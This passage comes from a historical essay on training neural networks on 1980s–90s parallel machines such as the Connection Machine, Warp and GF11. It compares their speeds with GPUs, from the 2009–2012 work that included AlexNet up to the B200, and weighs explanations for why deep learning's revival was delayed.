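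A machine training NETtalk with online update at 20 million connections per second, the speed Warp had reached by 1989, would finish ten passes in about 83 seconds. In that time the GF11 could make about 450 passes, with one weight change each, so it would learn faster only if 450 pooled changes were enough. Witbrock and Zagha thought the GF11 could conceivably take longer to learn NETtalk than a machine with a much lower rating.

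They could have changed the weights more often, but this would have slowed the machine. Each change required the processors to exchange and add up their results, which took about 56 clock cycles per weight on 512 processors, compared with about four to process one example. With just one example per processor between changes, the machine would have spent most of its time on updates, and Witbrock and Zagha estimated that its speed would fall to about 180 million. In 83 seconds it would then make only 90 passes, but about 2,100 weight changes.

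Pooled update can work better than online update. Witbrock trained recurrent networks, which feed some of their activity back into earlier layers, to recognize speech. With online update, the error tended to stop falling, even at a very low learning rate. Pooled update did not have this problem. Pooling also gives a stable estimate of the gradient, which methods such as conjugate gradient need in order to choose better steps. Farber's program could therefore partly make up for changing the weights infrequently by making better changes.

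Connections per second also has smaller flaws as a measure. It counts every weight equally, although weights on links from the input units take less work because the program doesn't have to pass errors back to the inputs. Such weights make up nearly nine-tenths of NETtalk's total but only half of the character network's, so NETtalk takes about 15 percent less arithmetic per connection. Programmers also timed different tasks. Zhang and colleagues included the time spent reading in the training examples, while Witbrock and Zagha excluded it because the GF11's disks were not yet working.

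Fjerdingstad and Greve (1991), in *Parallelizing Feed-Forward Artificial Neural Networks on Transputers*, also criticised the usual way of measuring performance. They tried several versions of both kinds of partitioning on a 48-processor machine and found it very difficult, if not impossible, to recommend one in general, because the best choice depended on the network and its task.

The table gives training speeds in millions of connections per second.

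| Machine and program | Speed | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| CM-1, 16,384 processors (Blelloch and Rosenberg) | 2.6 | Measured on NETtalk |
| CM-1, 65,536 processors (Blelloch and Rosenberg) | 13 | Reported for a larger network |
| Warp, 10 processors (Pomerleau and colleagues) | 17 | Measured on NETtalk; weights change every 90 examples |
| CM-2, 4,096 processors (Zhang and colleagues) | 2.5 | Measured on the character network; weights change every 64 examples |
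| CM-2, 65,536 processors (Zhang and colleagues) | 40 | Extrapolated from the 4,096-processor run; weights change every 1,024 examples |
| CM-2, 65,536 processors (Singer, using Farber's method) | 400–650 | Witbrock and Zagha's estimate; a full machine pools at least 65,536 examples |
| GF11, 356 processors (Witbrock and Zagha) | 901 | Measured on NETtalk without loading time; weights change every 12,022 examples |
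| GF11, 512 processors (Witbrock and Zagha) | 180 | Estimated for NETtalk; weights change every 512 examples |

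## Uses, decline and the comparison with GPUs, 1989 to 2026

While Carnegie Mellon trained its road-finding network on Warp, several groups used Connection Machines for problems in biology. At Thinking Machines, Xiru Zhang, Jill Mesirov and David Waltz built a system to predict the secondary structure of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and some stretches of the chain twist into a helix or line up side by side in a sheet. The system had to label each amino acid as helix, sheet or neither, using only the sequence.

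Three programs, called experts, each learned to predict protein structure by training on proteins whose structure was known. One was a neural network, another used statistics, and the third used memory-based reasoning, which answers from the most similar stored examples. A second neural network, the combiner, merged their answers into a final prediction. Zhang (1994), in *A hybrid algorithm for determining protein structure*, reported that the system was 66.4 percent accurate in tests on 107 proteins, better than each expert alone and all earlier published methods.

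The combiner did little better than a simple vote, since at least two experts were right for 64 percent of the amino acids. At least one was right for 77 percent, so no method of choosing among their answers could have exceeded that. For 20 percent, all three gave the same wrong answer. The team suspected that neighbouring amino acids, at least in the proteins then available, did not contain enough information, a problem that a faster computer would not have solved.

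A team at the University of Minnesota tried to predict a protein's full three-dimensional shape on the CM-5, the successor to the CM-2. The CM-5 used standard microprocessors, each able to run its own program. *Prediction of protein tertiary structure from sequences* describes a network of 40 million connections that trained at 76 million connections per second on 512 processors. It learned 111 proteins with an error under 2 percent, compared with 20 percent for random answers. The error stayed below 8 percent on the 15 of 24 test proteins that were related to those it had learned, but this is weak evidence that the network could handle unfamiliar proteins.

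### Simulating neurons that spike

In 1993 Niebur and Brettle, in *Efficient Simulation of Biological Neural Networks on Massively Parallel Supercomputers*, used a CM-2 to simulate brain tissue rather than train a network. Each of their 16,384 model neurons added up incoming signals and occasionally sent a brief pulse, or spike, through about 1,000 links. The simulation used time steps of a tenth of a millisecond. If neurons spiked 1.2 times a second, only about two would spike in any one step.

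Assigning one neuron to each processor was very wasteful, because when a neuron spiked, its processor had to go through its 1,000 links one by one while nearly all the others waited. Niebur and Brettle therefore spread each neuron's links over a group of 1,024 processors. When a neuron spiked, the machine broadcast its number to the group, and each processor handled one link. Each processor still calculated the state of its own neuron, but the links in its memory belonged mostly to other neurons.

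The new layout was 454 times faster than the simple one at 1.2 spikes per second and 106 times faster at 10. The gain shrank because the 16 groups had to wait for whichever had the most spikes. At 10 spikes per second, a group has one spike per step on average, but the busiest of the 16 has about three. If nearly every neuron spiked in every step, the simple layout was slightly faster. The new layout would therefore have done little to speed up backpropagation, which uses every unit for every example.

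Niebur and Brettle calculated that the CM-2 could hold up to 4,194,304 neurons. At that size, the machine's 512 megabytes of memory would give each neuron 128 bytes, far too little to store 1,000 links. Researchers did use the smaller simulation to study the cat's visual system.

### Digits on a workstation

One of the most influential networks of the period did not need a supercomputer. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained at AT&T Bell Laboratories to read digits from zip codes. It was an early convolutional network, in which small feature detectors scan the whole image using the same weights at every position. Its 98,442 connections therefore had only 2,578 independent weights.

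Training took about three days on a Sun SPARCstation 1 workstation. In that time the workstation made thirty passes through 9,840 digits, processing about 110,000 connections per second, one twenty-fourth of the speed of the quarter-size CM-1 on NETtalk. The network misread 3.4 percent of the test digits. Le Cun and colleagues attributed this success to the network's design, which left few weights to learn. They attributed the short training time partly to the redundancy of real data.

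A full CM-2 running Farber's method could have done the same number of calculations in five to eight minutes, even with only 15 percent of its processors in use. But with pooled update the weights would have changed only 30 times, so the network would probably have needed many more passes.

Waltz, who ran the artificial intelligence group at Thinking Machines, preferred memory-based reasoning to neural networks. The method suits a Connection Machine well because all the processors can compare their stored examples with a new case at the same time, and the machine then picks the best matches. It also needs no training, since it learns a new example just by storing it.

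### The end of Thinking Machines

Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1994 and later re-emerged as a small software firm. The usual explanation was that science funding fell after the Cold War. Taubes (1995), in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines*, instead blames managers who designed for artificial intelligence laboratories, few of which could afford $5 million for a CM-1. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had subsidised about 24 sales until press reports in 1991 led the government to end the subsidies. The CM-5 was slower than the CM-2 when it was announced, and the company lost $17 million in 1992.

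### Training on graphics processors

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are chips for drawing images, which requires doing the same calculation for many points at once. Early users had to rewrite a neural network as drawing operations, and the gains were modest. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write code for its GPUs in a language similar to C.

In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained deep belief networks on a GeForce GTX 280, a graphics card with 240 processing cores. These networks learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. The card was up to 70 times faster than a dual-core processor and cut the training time for a network with 100 million weights from several weeks to about a day. It put a million examples through a layer of 45 million weights in 29 minutes, or about 26 billion connections per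 second. That is 40 to 65 times the estimate for a full CM-2, although the learning procedure was not backpropagation.

As on the CM-1, moving data was the main difficulty. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices took about 20 milliseconds. Calculation accounted for only 0.5 percent of that time, and transfers to and from the graphics card took the rest. Raina and colleagues therefore kept the weights on the card and loaded examples in large blocks. They thought data partitioning alone suited their methods poorly because each weight change depends on the previous one, so they processed small batches of examples and also divided the work on each example among the cores.

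In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues returned to plain backpropagation with online updates, using the same model of card. They applied new distortions to all 60,000 training images before each pass, so training rarely repeated an image. Their best network had 12 million weights, trained for 114.5 hours and misclassified 35 of 10,000 test digits, fewer than any earlier method. The card performed up to 5 billion weight updates per second, about 8 to 12 times the estimate for the CM-2. The CM-2 would also have had to pool tens of thousands of examples before each change to the weights.

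*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a much larger descendant of Le Cun's network, usually called AlexNet. It had 60 million weights and learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet competition, the averaged predictions of seven such networks left the right category out of their top five guesses for 15.3 percent of the test images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Training one network took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards. The network was too big for one card's memory, so Krizhevsky and colleagues used network partitioning, putting half of the units on each card and letting the cards exchange data only at certain layers. They changed the weights after every 128 images.

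### AlexNet on a CM-2

How long would the same training have taken on a CM-2? *Hardware for Machine Learning (2016)* puts AlexNet's forward pass at 724 million multiply-and-add operations per image. Training made about 90 passes through 1.2 million images:

$$724\times10^{6} \times 1.2\times10^{6} \times 90 \approx 7.8\times10^{16}$$

At Farber's 1.3 billion connections per second, the forward passes alone would take 1.9 years. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* triples the forward count to allow for the backward pass, which gives 5.7 years. Witbrock and Zagha's estimate of 400 to 650 million connections per second during training gives 3.8 to 6.2 years. The two graphics cards were therefore about 250 to 400 times as fast.

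Even this estimate is too favorable to the CM-2. Farber's method stores one example per processor, but the activities of AlexNet's 650,000 units take up 2.6 megabytes, more than 300 times a processor's memory. If 300 processors pooled their memory, only one of them could calculate at a time. A practical program would have had to divide the network among the processors, as Zhang and colleagues did. At the speed they calculated, 40 million connections per second, training would take 62 years.

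The table compares the hardware. A teraflops is a thousand gigaflops. The B200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that came into wide use in 2025.

| | Full CM-2 | Two GTX 580 cards | One B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak, 32-bit numbers | over 10 gigaflops (4 for additions or multiplications alone) | 3.2 teraflops | about 75 teraflops |
| Peak, 16-bit numbers | – | – | about 2,250 teraflops |
| Sustained on neural networks | 3 gigaflops (forward pass) | about 1 teraflops (training AlexNet) | often around a third of peak |
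| Price | roughly $5 million, going by the CM-1 | $1,000 | tens of thousands of dollars |

A B200 running at a third of its peak speed is about 8,000 times as fast as the CM-2 if the B200 uses 32-bit numbers, and 250,000 times as fast if it uses 16-bit numbers. Neural networks work well with 16-bit numbers, so the larger ratio is closer to current practice.

Ignoring inflation, the two cards of 2012 outperformed the CM-2 per dollar by a factor of one to two million. Cireşan and colleagues wrote that computing power per euro had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. At that rate, it would grow between 40,000-fold and 8 million-fold over 23 years, so the gap is within the range expected from ordinary hardware progress.

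### What carried over

Hillis sees GPUs as descended from his machine. In an interview with Tamiko Thiel, who had worked on the design of the CM-1 and CM-2, he called them "basically little Connection Machines" (Thiel (2016), in *Danny Hillis interview*). He added that GPUs are better at broadcasting an operation to many processors than at communication between processors. Both machines apply one instruction to many pieces of data, but this similarity does not prove descent, since drawing images calls for the same kind of parallelism.

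Data partitioning with a global sum also remained in use. In *ImageNet Training in Minutes (2017)*, 512 processor chips each handled 64 images at a time, and the system combined their results before changing the weights. It trained AlexNet for 100 passes through the images in 24 minutes. Each weight change used about 32,000 examples, half as many as Farber's program would use on a full CM-2. LARS, a method that sets a separate learning rate for each layer, maintained accuracy at that size. By 2019, *Optimizing Network Performance for Distributed DNN Training on GPU Clusters* had reported a time of 1.5 minutes for a slightly different AlexNet.

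One-bit processors fell out of use. Waltz told Taubes that many early customers already ignored them and did most of their computing on the CM-2's floating-point units. Giving each weight its own processor made no sense on a card with 240 fast cores when the network had millions of weights. The hypercube also fell out of use, as GPU cores exchange data through common memory instead of passing messages along wires between chips.

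### Why it took two decades

Hillis and Farber, who both took part in this work, blame a lack of affordable computing power. Hillis recalled that the Connection Machine was still too slow and that its demonstrations, such as recognising a hammer or pliers, were "pretty crude". In R&D World's *Deep Learning Revitalizes Neural Networks to Match or Beat Humans* (2016), Farber wrote that neural networks faded in the mid-1990s because of overblown claims and a lull in parallel computing. He credited the revival to cheap GPUs, comparing a $30 million, 60-gigaflops Connection Machine with a one-teraflops card that cost about $100. The 60-gigaflops machine was probably a CM-5, since Farber's own program reached only about 3 gigaflops on the CM-2.

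Both men stood to benefit from the view that their ideas were right but early. Hillis's memory may also have been influenced by later trends. He told Thiel that the machine got its name because it would simulate connected neurons, but his 1981 proposal was about semantic networks.

The digit results of Cireşan and colleagues are better evidence for the same explanation, because their training method was more than twenty years old. By their count, training a network took over $10^{15}$ weight updates. A full CM-2 would have needed three to five months to make that many, since each example would have filled the memories of five processors. This was possible in principle, but hardly anyone could have reserved a machine worth millions of dollars for that long to train a digit recognizer.

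A shortage of data also mattered. NETtalk had 12,022 training examples and Le Cun's network had 9,840. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, labelled image collections contained only tens of thousands of images until shortly before 2012. Computing power can partly make up for a lack of data, as the distorted digits showed, but it could not have produced ImageNet, whose creators gathered 15 million photographs from the web and paid people online to label them.

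Training methods improved too. Krizhevsky and colleagues replaced the S-shaped function $\sigma$ with one that outputs zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. In one test this made a network learn six times faster, and they said they could not have experimented with such large networks without it. The change would have been easy to program in 1989. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks (2020)* found that by 2019, better methods had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44. Those methods would shorten the 62 years on a CM-2 to about 17 months. But researchers found many of them by running experiments on GPUs, so slow hardware probably delayed their discovery too.

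Sara Hooker offers another explanation in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), arguing that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware, not because they are better. She counts the Connection Machine among the parallel computers whose designs favoured languages such as Lisp and Prolog and suited neural networks poorly. This describes the CM-1 fairly, since it multiplied slowly. It fits the CM-2 less well, because that machine's floating-point units let Farber's program run at about 3 gigaflops.

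A machine's original purpose is a poor guide to how well it trains neural networks. IBM designed the GF11 for physics, and GPUs were designed for graphics. Hooker calls the usefulness of GPUs for neural networks a "hardware fluke". Their market set GPUs apart from the earlier machines. Thinking Machines depended on a few subsidised buyers, while millions of people bought graphics cards to play games, which paid for the development of faster ones.
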